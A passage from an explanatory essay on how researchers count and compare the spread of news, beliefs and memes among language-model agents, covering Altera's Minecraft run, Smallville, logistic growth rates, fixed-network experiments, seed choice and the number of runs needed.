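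Crediting the first exposure makes sense for awareness, since that is when an agent learns that the church exists, but it may be wrong for conversion. An agent might ignore Norman nine times and start using his words only when a friend does, but the network would still credit Norman. If the religion spreads as a complex contagion, several exposures share the credit. The keyword rule's errors also carry over into the network. If Ben complains about the Spaghetti Monster to a neighbour who has never heard of it, and the neighbour later repeats the words, Ben's complaint becomes the neighbour's critical exposure.

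The same records could partly make up for the missing control. A convert with no earlier exposure must have got the keyword from outside the game's conversations, most likely from the model's training. Counting these converts would give a minimum number of agents that came up with the keywords on their own.

### Memes that nobody planted

In the same run, Altera studied memes, which it defines as open-ended ideas that agents produce spontaneously. Because no one had planted these ideas, Altera had no keywords to start from, so it used a language model to find some. The model summarised each agent's goals in chronological order and included keywords for common ideas, themes and group names. Altera used these summaries to compile a list of topics, with keywords such as "eco", "dance" and "meditation", then searched for each topic in the agents' records.

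Agents in towns produced considerably more memes per head than agents in the countryside. Ecological themes were common in Woodhaven, and pranks were popular in Clearwater. Topics rose and fell at different times in different towns. Altera concluded that memes need a minimum population density and amount of social contact to spread, and that different societies transmit them independently.

A comparison between crowded towns and sparse countryside can show that memes are more common where agents are closer together. Altera would have needed to test several densities in between to find a threshold. There are also simpler explanations for what the agents in each town talked about. The agents' starting memories place Woodhaven in a forest, and its name suggests trees, so a language model might well come up with ecological projects there without one agent influencing another. Each town also started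 with only 33 agents, and their personalities were random, so a few agents inclined to play pranks could explain the talk of pranks in Clearwater.

It is unclear which records Altera searched. According to the main text, it converted the agents' conversations into memes, and the caption of its meme map refers to speech. According to the methods section, it summarised the agents' goals and looked for memes in their goal histories, and the published prompt is for summarising "intents". An agent exposes its listeners to an idea by saying "let's plant some trees", but not by having tree planting as a private goal, and two agents may have the same goal simply because they have similar personalities. If Altera counted goals, its results show which interests agents shared, and transmission is only one possible reason for sharing them.

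The last of the 13 topics on the published list is "Oak Log Crafting Syndrome", an error in which agents rely too heavily on particular resources. The model's instructions described it as an expert in reasoning errors and looping errors, among other things, so it is not surprising that it reported one. But agents that run on the same software can all develop the same fault independently, so this "meme" may have been common without ever spreading.

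The Church of the Flying Spaghetti Monster is first on the list of memes, followed by pasta-themed gatherings, which the list describes as often linked to the church. Altera wanted to compare spontaneous memes with a planted religion, but the planted religion appears among the memes. Meadowbrook, where the priests started, is also one of the three towns for which Altera plots meme counts. It is unclear from the text whether those counts include the church. If they do, the priests' preaching accounts for some of Meadowbrook's "spontaneous" culture and some of the gap between towns and countryside. The pasta gatherings create the opposite problem for the religious count, because an agent that organises one just to socialise is counted as an indirect convert.

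The two counts also treat time differently. Altera's map marks agents whose speech contained a meme in the past two minutes, and its meme curves can fall when agents lose interest, but the number of direct converts can never fall. The counting rules therefore partly explain why memes appear to come and go while the religion keeps growing. Altera did observe that some converts kept using the keywords often. Counting how many agents had said "Spaghetti Monster" in the past two minutes, throughout the run, would show whether these converts were typical or whether most mentioned it once and then stopped.

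### Counting stance instead of words

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the 500-agent run or a recount of its logs by stance (whether each speaker accepts, rejects or merely mentions the religion). Researchers have since used measures of this kind in other agent societies.

*Ask WhAI* (2025) tracks agents' beliefs by questioning them after each encounter. In one scenario, researchers ask whether an infection triggered an illness and sort the answers into "skeptical", "neutral" and "believes". Agents can move in either direction, so the number of believers can fall. Repeated questioning could keep an agent thinking about the topic unless the software leaves the questions out of its memory.

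In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured spread by what agents chose to write down. They gave one of six coding agents an ideology, such as devotion to whale welfare, and a drive to spread it. At the end of each run, the agents received a warning that their context was about to be wiped and had one last turn to save notes in a memory file. A language model then scored each file from 0 to 3, and the researchers counted an agent as infected only if its file scored 3, which meant the file clearly advocated the ideology. They also considered judging the full record of each agent's behaviour or questioning agents afterwards, but found these methods noisy.

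Based on their words in the table, Ada, Ben and Cleo would all fail this test, and Dev would pass if he showed the same enthusiasm in his notes. But the test counts an agent that doesn't take notes as uninfected, even if it talks only about the ideology. In one experiment, agents running on the model DeepSeek V3.2 did not end up writing to memory, which Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute mainly to a lack of capability.

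Someone with the logs could recount the converts to Altera's religion without running a new simulation. They could take a random sample of 100 direct converts, read everything each one said about the church, and estimate the share that had accepted it to within about ten percentage points. To find agents like Dev, they would also have to read a sample of the agents that the keyword rule didn't count as converts.

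## Turning one count into a comparable score

In Smallville, 13 of 25 agents knew about a party after two days. In Minecraft, the number of converts among 500 agents was still rising after two hours. Even if both studies had detected spread in the same way, we could not tell from these results which society spread information faster, because a count also depends on the size of the society, the number of seed agents and the length of the run. A growth rate adjusts for all three, but calculating one requires an assumption about how news spreads.

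### A growth rate from two counts

The simplest growth model assumes that informed agents meet uninformed ones at random, as if the whole society were mingling in one large room. Let $N$ be the number of agents and $I$ the number that know the news, including the seed agents. Each informed agent tells the news to others at a constant rate $r$, say 1.5 times a day. The count goes up only if the listener has not heard the news before, and the chance of that is the uninformed share of the society, $(N-I)/N$. So

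$$\frac{dI}{dt}=r\,I\,\frac{N-I}{N}.$$

This produces a logistic curve, which is S-shaped: growth is slow while few agents know the news, fastest when half of them do, and slow again when hardly anyone is left to tell. The odds $I/(N-I)$, meaning the number of informed agents per uninformed agent, behave more simply. Their logarithm rises at the constant speed $r$:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{I}{N-I}=\frac{N}{I(N-I)}\,\frac{dI}{dt}=r.$$

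To find $r$, take the logarithm of the odds at the end, subtract the logarithm of the odds at the start, and divide by the time between them. With $I_0$ informed agents at the start and $I_T$ at time $T$, this gives

$$r=\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{I_T\,(N-I_0)}{I_0\,(N-I_T)}.$$

For the party, the odds rose from 1:24 to 13:12, a 26-fold increase, so the growth rate $r$ is $\ln(26)/2$, or about 1.63 a day. For Sam's candidacy, they rose from 1:24 to 8:17, which gives about 1.21 a day. While few agents know the news, the count doubles roughly every $\ln(2)/r$ days, which is about 10 hours for the party and 14 hours for the candidacy.

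The growth rate is most useful for comparing societies of different sizes. If a single seed agent started the same news in a town of 1,000 agents and the news spread at a growth rate of 1.63 a day, only about 25 agents would know it after two days. The share of agents who knew would be 52% in Smallville and 2.5% in the larger town, although the growth rate was the same in both. The news would need a growth rate of about 3.5 a day to reach 52% of the larger town in two days.

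Smallville's agents sleep, so its doubling time should be converted to waking hours before it is compared with that of a society of programs that never sleep. If Smallville's agents are awake for 16 hours a day, the doubling time for news of the party is about 7 waking hours.

The formula is also too sensitive to each additional agent when nearly everyone knows the news. In Smallville, going from 12 to 13 informed agents raises the growth rate by 0.08, but going from 23 to 24 raises it by 0.37. If all 25 agents know the news, the formula gives no finite value. A researcher who expects nearly everyone to hear the news should therefore count earlier.

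The rate is also no more reliable than the counts behind it. Yu and colleagues found that between 4 and 12 agents knew about Sam's candidacy in repeated runs of the same town. If those runs also lasted two days, the growth rate varied from 0.76 to 1.55. In the original run, the growth rates for the party and the candidacy differed by only about half that range.

### What two counts leave open

The formula gives a growth rate for any two counts, regardless of how the news spread. The growth model has one unknown, $r$, and the starting and final counts are just enough to determine it. The model therefore always fits these counts perfectly, and no data are left to test it.

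For example, suppose Isabella had been the only agent in Smallville that ever mentioned the party, and every uninformed agent had the same constant chance per hour of running into her. If that chance were just large enough to inform half of the other 24 agents in two days, the final count would again be 13. After the first day, though, about 8 agents would know, because she would find the most uninformed listeners at the beginning, compared with about 4 under random mingling, where growth starts slowly. A count at the end of the first day would therefore have helped to tell the two explanations apart. Isabella was eager enough that her own telling could plausibly account for much of the spread.

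The growth model would fail differently for a complex contagion. Each informed agent would spread the claim less effectively early on, when few listeners have heard it from anyone else, so no constant $r$ would describe the whole run.

Chance matters most at the start. With one seed agent and a growth rate of 1.63, the first successful telling takes about 15 hours on average. In the random version of this growth model, the standard deviation of that wait is also about 15 hours, a large part of a two-day run. A late first telling delays the later ones, so the final count may be low even if the agents are as talkative and as willing to believe each other as in other runs.

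### Fitting the whole curve

With counts from many time points, researchers can check whether a growth model has the right shape. Tian, Mohler and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning dynamics from online-offline systems of LLM agents*, using news about protests and violence in the Philippines. They simulated 128 agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, each linked at random to five others. Each agent had one of 32 personalities, defined by high or low settings on five traits such as openness and extraversion. The researchers gave a news item to one agent that was willing to share it, then ran 15 rounds. In each round, an agent that had not yet shared the item got one chance to do so for each contact that had already shared it. They ran the simulation five times for each of ten news items. The resulting curve measures adoption, which here means sharing the item.

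Tian and colleagues fitted two kinds of model. The first was a logistic regression, which uses the same S-shaped function as the logistic growth curve, but to estimate the probability that an individual agent shares the news. It has one number for each of the 32 personalities and one for whether the event was violent. They then simulated the network with these 33 numbers to predict the overall curve.

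The second was a mean-field model, which replaces each agent's actual contacts with the average state of the society. In its simplest form it is the growth model above with $r=k\tau$, where $k$ is the number of contacts and $\tau$ is the rate at which news passes along one link. Tian and colleagues used two values of $\tau$ because, in a separate test with 50 news items, the personalities fell into two groups, one that shared the news about 5% of the time and one that shared it about 82% of the time. The fitted rates were 0.013 for the reluctant group and 0.285 for the willing one.

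The mean-field model's typical error was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 4.1 for the regression, even though it had only two adjustable rates. This doesn't mean it describes the agents better, because Tian and colleagues chose those rates to match the average curve and then measured the error on the same curve. They fitted the regression to individual decisions instead, so getting within about 4 points of the curve is arguably more impressive. (A reduced regression with only the two personality groups missed by 13.9 points.) Both models describe averages over many runs, so we can infer little from a good fit about how far a single run might stray.

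Because the spread involves two rates, a single growth rate calculated from two counts depends on when the researcher stops. The willing agents share quickly, and then the curve flattens between 80% and 90% as the reluctant ones slowly follow. Suppose that three quarters of the agents are willing, an assumed figure that reproduces this plateau. For the same agents, the two-count formula would give a growth rate of about 1.0 per round if the researcher stopped after 5 rounds, and about 0.44 after 15. Studies that are to be compared should therefore count at about the same stage of the spread, or publish the whole curve.

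### The same agents with more acquaintances

Random mingling is a poor description of a town where agents mostly talk to people they know. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) shows how much this matters for the Smallville count. Itkin used a surrogate, a statistical stand-in for the language model that takes little compute. He asked DeepSeek to make a set of decisions about whether to tell an acquaintance about the party and whether to attend it, then fitted two simple formulas to the answers. One gives the chance of telling someone, which rises with the strength of the relationship, and the other gives the chance of attending. He then simulated two days of word of mouth among 25 agents without calling a language model again.

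With about six acquaintances per agent, an average of 11.4 agents heard about the party and 4.5 attended, close to the 13 and 5 in the original. But Itkin did not have Smallville's actual relationship network, so he assumed one, and the result depended heavily on that assumption. The last two columns of this table follow from his counts if those counts include the seed agent, as the original 13 does.

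| Acquaintances per agent | Agents that knew, out of 25 | Reach | Growth rate per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | About 7 | 25% | 1.1 |
| About 6 | 11.4 | 43% | 1.5 |
| 10 | About 19 | 75% | 2.2 |
| Everyone can talk to everyone | 25 | 100% | No finite value |

The formulas for the agents' decisions are the same in every row. Going from four acquaintances to ten tripled reach and doubled the growth rate, even though the agents were just as persuasive, talkative and credulous as before. In Park and colleagues' run, news of the party reached 13 agents and news of the candidacy reached 8, a smaller difference than that tripling.

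Itkin calls his reproduction semi-quantitative and does not claim to have predicted 13. That caution is right, because a researcher free to choose the number of acquaintances could have matched almost any count. The published figures for Smallville don't determine which number to use. Over the two days, the average agent went from knowing of about 4 others to about 18, a range that includes both six and ten.

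His firmer finding is that letting everyone talk to everyone overestimates the spread. The growth-rate formula assumes this kind of random mingling, so the 1.63 for the party is best read as a summary of one town with one network, not as a property of GPT-3.5 Turbo that would carry over to another town.

*Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) provides an example with live language-model agents. One of its 30 simulated social experiments, each based on a study of people, compares two networks of 16 agents with four contacts each. The contacts are random in one network and clustered in the other, where an agent's contacts tend to be connected to one another. Two agents in each network adopt something at the start. In one pair of runs, 7 of the other 14 agents adopted it in the random network, compared with 4 of 14 in the clustered one.

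Agents in the clustered network were not harder to convince. Only 8 of them ever received a notification that a contact had adopted, and half of those 8 adopted. In the random network all 14 received one, and again half adopted. Reach by adoption is the product of two shares:

$$\text{reach}=\text{share exposed}\times\text{share of exposed agents that adopt}.$$

The share of agents that adopted is the share that heard the news times the share of those that then adopted, which gives $1\times 0.5=50\%$ in the random network and $0.57\times 0.5=29\%$ in the clustered one. The first factor depends on earlier adopters as well as on the network, since the news stopped spreading when four agents linking the cluster to the rest declined to adopt. Publishing both factors takes no extra work if the software logs messages, and it shows whether a low count comes from agents that never heard or agents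 that were not interested. Over five pairs of runs, the clustered network did worse three times, better once and equally well once, so a single pair does not reliably show even which network does better.

### What two language models would need to share

The safest way to compare how far news spreads among agents running on model A and agents running on model B is to give both societies the same personas, network and software. But if agents choose whom to approach, the model partly determines the network. Fixing the network isolates what agents do with news once they meet, while letting agents form it shows how the society behaves as a whole. Either is reasonable to measure, but a result for model A from one kind of study cannot be compared with a result for model B from the other.

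The researcher also has to decide how much the agents may talk. If news reaches 13 of 25 agents in both societies over two days, but A's agents hold 150 conversations and B's hold 300, each agent takes part in an average of 12 conversations in A and 24 in B. Dividing the logarithm of the 26-fold rise in the odds by conversations per agent, instead of by days, gives 0.27 for A and 0.14 for B, because B's agents took twice as many conversations to spread the news as far. A fixed budget of conversations, turns and text per turn removes this difference. Without one, a researcher can report growth both per day and per conversation.

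The wording of a prompt can change a score substantially. Zheng and colleagues tested five paraphrases of the general instruction that tells agents what role to play. Their score is the share of simulated effects that go in the same direction as in the human study, minus the share that go in the opposite direction. It was 0.453 with the original instruction, 0.220 with the worst paraphrase and 0.593 with the best. They varied the role instruction, not a planted message, but a planted invitation is also text in a prompt, and there is no obvious reason why it should be less sensitive to wording. If model A responds well to one wording, a test that uses only that wording will make it look better than it is. Writing several versions of the seed and using each equally often with both models avoids this.

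An unseeded control prevents a different mistake, which is crediting planted information for what agents would have done anyway. In another of Zheng and colleagues' experiments, 12 agents read a comment one after another and vote on it. All 12 upvoted the comment whether it started with one upvote, no votes or a downvote, so the planted vote had no effect. Without the other two conditions, the result with a starting upvote would have looked like perfect herding, with every agent following the first vote. Similarly, a model that spontaneously invents Valentine's parties would look good at spreading invitations if there were no unseeded run for comparison.

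Finally, the detection method must work equally well for both models. Suppose that interviews never produce a false "yes" but miss 20% of the agents that have heard the news. If 12 of the 24 agents other than the seed agent say "yes", the true number is about 15, and the growth rate over two days is 1.88 instead of 1.63. A newer model may be better at finding the party in its memories when asked, which would raise its count even if the news had spread no further. The researcher can check for this by reading the complete memories of a random sample of agents in each society, including those that said "no", and calculating how often the interview was wrong.

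### Random seeds in Indian villages

The choice of seed agent can matter as much as the choice of model. News of the party started with an agent who works in a café, and we don't know how far it would have spread from one who stays at home. Economists have studied the same problem in human communities, and their experiments are a good guide to randomising the choice of seed.

Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2014), in *Using Gossips to Spread Information*, planted the news in 213 Indian villages that anyone who called a certain number, free of charge, would win either a mobile phone or some cash. The odds of winning the phone did not depend on how many people called, so villagers had no reason to keep the news to themselves. The researchers told three to five households in each village and counted the calls. They picked the households at random in 71 villages, respected elders in another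 71, and people whom other villagers had named as good at spreading information in the last 71.

Villages with random seeds produced an average of 8.1 calls, those with elders 6.9, and those with nominated gossips 11.7. The news, the reward and the way of counting were the same everywhere. An experimenter who had planted the news with elders in one region and gossips in another might have concluded that people in the second region were much more talkative. Choosing elders, a seemingly sensible option because they are prominent, did no better than choosing people at random. In a later version of the paper, Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2019) added a trial in 521 villages in another state, using information about immunization camps, and again found that news spread more widely from nominated people.

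The gossips were well placed in their villages. To measure this, Banerjee and colleagues use diffusion centrality, the expected number of times that anyone hears a piece of news that starts with a given person. Let $\mathbf{g}$ be a table with a 1 for every pair of people who are linked and a 0 for every other pair, $q$ the chance that an informed person tells a given contact in one period, and $T$ the number of periods. The centralities of all the people are

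$$DC=\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T}(q\mathbf{g})^t\right)\mathbf{1},$$

where multiplying by $\mathbf{1}$, a column of ones, adds up each person's row. With one period, the score is just $q$ times the number of contacts. With two, contacts of contacts count as well. Take an agent with four contacts that each have four contacts of their own, and let $q=0.5$. Its score is $0.5\times 4+0.25\times 16=6$. If each of the four contacts had ten contacts instead, the score would be $2+0.25\times 40=12$. Both agents know the same number of others, but news from the second generates twice as many hearings. Repeated hearings count each time, so this is a measure of exposures and not of reach.

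Most of the gossips' advantage remained when the economists controlled for network position, measured by diffusion centrality, although the estimate became less precise. They suggest that villagers may also have considered who is talkative, charismatic or listened to, or that the study measured the network imperfectly. In a simulation, the seed agent's persona could similarly affect how far information spreads.

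Unlike the economists, a researcher with a simulated town can run the same community again with a different seed agent. A fair comparison would draw a seed agent at random for each run and use the same list of draws for both models. Because the software records who can talk to whom, the researcher could also calculate every seed agent's centrality and check that a surprising result did not come from a few well-connected ones.

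The village calls measure adoption, whereas the Smallville interviews measured awareness, so their numbers mean different things. Banerjee and colleagues chose news that people could act on without trusting whoever told them. Random seeding would work just as well for a rumour that listeners have reason to doubt, but the averages might be quite different.

### How many runs are enough

Banerjee and colleagues needed 71 villages for each method because a village, like a run, gives one observation of how far news spreads. Zheng and colleagues apply the same rule to agents by treating a whole group or network as one experimental unit. If news reaches 50% of 1,000 agents on model A and 45% of 1,000 agents on model B, the difference will be statistically significant in a test that treats the agents as independent. That result is misleading because the researcher has only one observation of each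 model.

The number of runs needed depends on how much the counts vary between runs and how small a difference the researcher wants to detect. For two models with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ between runs and a true difference of $\delta$ agents, the usual approximation for the number of runs per model is

$$n=\frac{2\sigma^2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, which wrongly reports a difference in 5% of cases where there is none. The 0.84 comes from requiring 80% power, meaning the test should detect a real difference of this size four times out of five.

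If the standard deviation is 4 agents and the researcher wants to detect a difference of 3, then $n=2\times 16\times 7.84/9$, or about 28 runs per model and 56 in total. The 4 is an assumption, because no one has repeated Smallville often enough to measure the variation well. The standard deviation was 2.5 in Choi and colleagues' three runs with a swine flu article and 0.6 in their three without one. But Yu and colleagues found a range of 4 to 12 agents for the candidacy, which would suggest a standard deviation of more than 4 if it came from only three runs.

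| Assumed standard deviation | Difference to detect | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 agents | 3 agents | 11 |
| 4 agents | 5 agents | 11 |
| 4 agents | 3 agents | 28 |
| 4 agents | 1 agent | 251 |
| 10 agents | 3 agents | 175 |

The last row is plausible, because Banerjee and Moghaddas found claims for which identical starting conditions led to one of two very different outcomes. If half the runs ended with 2 informed agents and half with 22, the standard deviation would be 10. No run would end near the average of 12, so it would make more sense to compare how often the news spread widely.

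If the standard deviation is 4 agents, five runs per condition, the number that both Tian and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues used, would reliably detect a difference of about 7 agents at best. That is enough to distinguish a society that barely spreads news from one that spreads it to almost everyone, but not to rank two similar models. Zheng and colleagues remove some of the variation by pairing runs, so that both conditions start with the same agents and environment. If pairing gave the two counts a correlation of 0.5, it would halve the number of runs needed. Pairing does not remove the language models' own randomness, which may well be the larger source of variation.

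Cost used to be a good reason not to repeat runs. Park and colleagues spent thousands of dollars on one run, and most researchers could not afford 56 at that price. Itkin spent a few dollars on language-model decisions for his whole study, which included several simulations, Smallville among them. A sensible compromise is to use a cheap surrogate to test many networks and seed agents, then pay for full runs only on the ones that matter.

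### Does the count have to match human behaviour?

Larooij and Törnberg raise a more basic question than whether one simulated society can be compared with another. They argue that researchers rarely show that these simulations represent the social processes they are meant to represent. In their review of 35 studies, 22 relied only on subjective checks as their main form of validation, such as asking whether the agents seemed believable. Most rested on a single run, and none did the sensitivity analysis needed to find out which settings drive the results. Larooij and Törnberg liken drawing conclusions from one run to drawing them from a single-case study.

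Their standard is operational validity, meaning that a simulation must be accurate enough for its intended purpose. A believable conversation about a party does little to establish this. If the purpose is to learn how news spreads, researchers need to check who tells whom, how often and under what circumstances. They add that comparing a new simulation with an older one, as Yu and colleagues did with Smallville, only helps if someone has validated the older one. They also doubt that simulations built on language models can gain trust in either of the ways earlier ones did. Some earlier simulations were carefully calibrated against data about real people, which is hard to do for agents described in a paragraph. Others were so simple that their mechanism was obvious, which is not true of a large language model.

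Zheng and colleagues' results support the objection, particularly for spread through networks. The best of their eight language models scored 0.847 when they asked it to predict the direction of each human result, but only 0.453 when its agents had to produce the effect by interacting. In the category covering networks and communication, the average simulation score across the models was 0.011, so effects in the wrong direction were almost as common as effects in the right one. Agents following fixed rules, which the best-scoring model wrote in a single attempt, scored 0.853 overall, so the tasks were possible. A model may be able to explain how rumours spread among people even if they spread differently among its agents.

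The best reply is that a diffusion count can be about the agents themselves rather than people. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed only studies that present their agents as representing human behaviour. If the aim is to find out how a false belief would spread through a company's network of software agents, the agents are the system of interest, and it isn't a defect that they herd more readily than people do. The count of 13 agents in Smallville is direct evidence about 25 programs with that particular software, network and host, though it is weak evidence about villages.

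This reply answers the demand for human realism but not the rest of the criticism. One run of one town cannot support a claim about agents in general, because the researcher still has to show that the result holds with a different network, with different wording and across repeated runs.

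## Controlled experiments on fixed networks

In a fixed-network experiment, the researcher decides in advance which agents can hear from which others. At each step, the software prompts the model for one decision, such as whether to share a post, and logs the answer. News can spread without an agent having to walk into a cafe, start a conversation or retrieve the right memory. This design therefore suits a researcher who wants to change the network, reword the message and repeat the run a hundred times better than a simulated town does.

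Fixing the network makes causes much easier to identify. The researcher can run the same agents with the same seed on two networks, and any difference beyond chance must come from the network. But the agents do very little. They don't choose whom to talk to, and in the strictest designs they don't even write messages.

Five studies show the range of such designs. *Large Language Model-driven Multi-Agent Simulation for News Diffusion Under Different Network Structures* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) followed fake news stories. *Simulating Rumor Spreading in Social Networks using LLM Agents* (Hu, Liakopoulos and colleagues, 2025) followed rumours, and *Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs* (Jain, Krishnamurthy and Zhang, 2025) followed correct answers to questions. The other two are Baumann and Starnini's study of political posts and Banerjee and Moghaddas's study of weather forecasts.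 In the table, hubs are agents with far more contacts than most.

| Study | Model | Agents | Networks | Seed | Outcome counted | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 288 or 300 | Random; with hubs; tight clusters joined by brokers | One story, given to the best-connected agent | Received the story; forwarded it | Five stories; total not given |
| Hu and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | 100 or 168 | Random; with hubs; small-world; part of Facebook | Four rumours, given to random or best-connected agents | Calls the rumour true | Not given |
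| Baumann and Starnini | Mistral 7B | 1,000 | Two random; one with hubs | One post, shared by 2% to 26% of agents | Shares the post | 100 per combination |
| Banerjee and Moghaddas | Qwen2.5 3B, repeated on Mistral 7B | 30 | Clustered ring; the same ring rewired at random; with hubs | One forecast, accepted by 12% or 15% of agents | Adopts the forecast | 100 per network for clustering, 15 to 20 elsewhere |
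| Jain and colleagues | Mostly Llama 3.1 8B | 100 in most tests | With hubs; random; chain; tree | Documents with the correct answer, given to 35% of agents | Chooses the correct answer | Five per wording in one test |

### Two early studies

Li and colleagues gave each agent a persona and asked it whether it would share a story with its friends. They tracked the agents that received the story separately from those that forwarded it, which roughly matches the difference between awareness and adoption. Over seven simulated days, the story reached half of the agents fastest in the network with hubs and slowest in the one made of tight clusters, where it soon spread throughout one cluster but was slow to reach the others.

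That ranking reflects both the shape of the network and the choice of starting agent. The story always started with the best-connected agent, which gave it a bigger head start in the network with hubs than in the others. The researchers also dropped every run in which the first agent declined to forward the story, so their results apply only to stories that spread past that agent.

The basic prompt contained the persona and the story but not the number of friends who had shared it, so hearing it from a second friend couldn't make it more persuasive. This design ruled out complex contagion. Under these conditions, the main effect of clustering is that agents repeat the story to others who have already heard it, which doesn't help it spread.

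Hu and colleagues planted four rumours at once, including claims that a living dinosaur had turned up in Yellowstone and that three ales a day can heal cancer. On each of 500 turns, one agent read the posts visible to it, wrote a new one and marked every rumour true or false. Some agents rejected a rumour they had earlier accepted, so the number of believers could fall as well as rise. At its peak, the most successful rumour convinced about half of the agents in the small-world network, where most links are local and a few are long. The rumours did worse on the other three networks.

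The comparison has two weaknesses. First, every agent saw the full list of rumours on each of its turns, so it could call one true without having read it in a friend's post. The researchers asked agents in the prompt not to let the list affect their judgment, but they describe no control run without planted rumours that could show whether the agents complied. Second, each run had 500 turns, which is five per agent in a network of 100 but only about three in the Facebook network of 168. Agents updated their beliefs only on their own turns, which may partly explain why rumours spread so little in the Facebook network.

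### Measuring an adoption curve

Banerjee and Moghaddas measured their adoption curve with one question about an agent's ten peers, so they didn't need a society. They didn't even wait for the model to write its answer. A language model gives every possible next piece of text a score, so they took the scores for the beginnings of ADOPT and DECLINE, $\ell_A$ and $\ell_D$, and calculated

$$p_{\text{adopt}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell_A-\ell_D)}}.$$

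Equal scores give a probability of 50%. One query per point is enough, whereas Baumann and Starnini asked their model 200 times per point and counted the YES answers.

The threshold is the number of endorsing peers at which the probability of adoption reaches 50%. It depends on three things:

- **How plausible the claim is.** On Mistral 7B, a forecast of 22°C for Boston needed 2.1 peers, 35°C needed 5.2 and 45°C needed 9.9. (The fractions come from drawing straight lines between whole numbers of peers.)
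- **How reliable the source is.** On Qwen, a plausible forecast needed three endorsements from professional meteorologists, but 9.4 from people described as known for spreading rumours.
- **The agent's disposition.** This covers the whole range, from the credulous persona to the hardened one that never adopted.

The researchers propose that the model compares the claim with what it already believes, and that a larger mismatch takes more peers to overcome. They tested this by adding beliefs to the prompt. When they added that Boston was in a record heat wave, the same ordinary 22°C forecast became much harder for the model to accept. On Mistral, changing what the agent believed about a source's track record moved the threshold by up to 8.9 peers.

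They then measured the threshold for all 27 combinations of three claims, three sources and three personas. A statistical model in which each factor raises or lowers the threshold by a fixed number of peers explained 92% of the variation for Qwen and 80% for Mistral. So an expert source can largely make up for an implausible claim. The statistical model describes the agents' behaviour, and the researchers don't claim to have found a matching quantity inside the language models.

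The standard persona weakens the result somewhat. It describes the agent as a reasonable person and adds, "If enough trusted peers accept a claim, you tend to accept it too". That is close to an instruction to have a threshold, so finding one is unsurprising. But the persona doesn't specify where the threshold lies or that it should move with the temperature in the forecast.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, also found S-shaped responses when agents updated their opinions after hearing from peers, which suggests that the S-shape isn't just a product of this persona. The threshold differed greatly between models. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its opinion only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed with it, while a dissenting minority was enough for GPT-4o mini. Moving an agent from yes to no also took a different amount of pressure than moving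 it from no to yes. An adoption curve is therefore specific to the model, prompt and claim.

### Two of ten and twenty of a hundred

Baumann and Starnini found that agents can respond very differently to a post even when the same fraction of their contacts share it. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post shared it with a probability of at most 1%, while one that saw 20 of its 100 contacts share it did so with a probability between 20% and 94%, depending on the post.

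An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once about 6 or 7 of them (about 30%) had shared. An agent with 152 contacts needed roughly 12 to 18 (about 10%). The required number therefore rises with the number of contacts, while the required fraction falls.

The next table gives the share of agents that must start with the post for half of all agents to end up with it. Baumann and Starnini calculated these figures from the measured responses, and their full simulations closely match the calculations.

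| Post | Random network, 2 contacts on average | Random network, 5 contacts on average | Network with hubs, about 6 contacts on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody should have the right to own a gun | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |
| Migration must be limited | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| The police should be defunded | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| Migration must be stopped | Not reached with 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |

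Three of the posts spread more easily when agents had more contacts, while the gun post spread best on the sparsest network. Most agents on that network had so few contacts that one sharer was a large part of what they saw, and one was usually enough to make them share the gun post. Each new sharer of that post brought in an average of 0.79 more agents who needed only one sharing contact. Each generation of sharers was therefore only about a fifth smaller than the last, and a small seed could grow until many agents had two sharing contacts. For the other three posts, the average was between 0.03 and 0.33, so small seeds died out quickly.

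Extra contacts slowed the spread of the gun post but sped up the spread of the others, so a researcher who tested only some of the posts could reach the opposite conclusion from one who tested the rest. Researchers who report how "network density" affects agents should therefore specify what the agents were spreading.

Once the researchers had measured the responses, they could replace the model with a table of probabilities and predict the spread on any network with the same range of contact numbers. This worked because each agent's answer depended only on the post and two numbers. Measuring the responses took about two million queries per post. The researchers also tried a shortcut, averaging the responses over all the contact numbers that occur in the network with hubs, but it predicted that 1% of agents or fewer could start a global spread, when the real figure was 4% to 13%. Agents with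 ten or more contacts made up 11% of that network but had 94% of the weight in the average.

This matters for Banerjee and Moghaddas' society of 30 agents, where the software converted the share of each agent's contacts who believed the forecast into a number out of ten. An agent with six contacts, one of whom believed the forecast, read that about two of its ten peers did. If Qwen also responds to the number of contacts, the counts on that network would be different if agents were shown their actual numbers. Comparisons between their networks should be less affected, since they used the same conversion everywhere.

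The software's handling of refusals could also raise the counts for political posts. If the model refused to take a position five times in a row, the software used a coin toss to decide whether the agent shared the post. An agent that always refused would therefore share a post half the time at its first exposure, and would get another toss whenever one more contact shared it.

### The same seed on two networks

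In a hypothetical example, 12 agents form a circle, numbered like the hours on a clock, and each has four contacts. In the clustered network, these are the agents one and two places away on each side. In the long-link network, they are the agents one and five places away on each side. Agents 1 and 2 start with a claim, and any other agent adopts it once two of its contacts have.

In the clustered network, agents 3 and 12 are each in contact with both seed agents, so they adopt the claim in the first step. Agent 4 then has two contacts that have adopted it (2 and 3), and so does agent 11 (1 and 12). The claim spreads around the circle in both directions and reaches everyone after five steps.

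In the long-link network, agent 1 is linked to agents 2, 6, 8 and 12, and agent 2 to agents 1, 3, 7 and 9. Six agents hear the claim straight away, but each from only one source, so none adopts it and reach is 0% instead of 100%.

| Network | Two contacts needed | One contact needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clustered (links one and two places away) | All 12 agents after five steps | All 12 agents after three steps |
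| Long-link (links one and five places away) | Only the two seed agents | All 12 agents after two steps |

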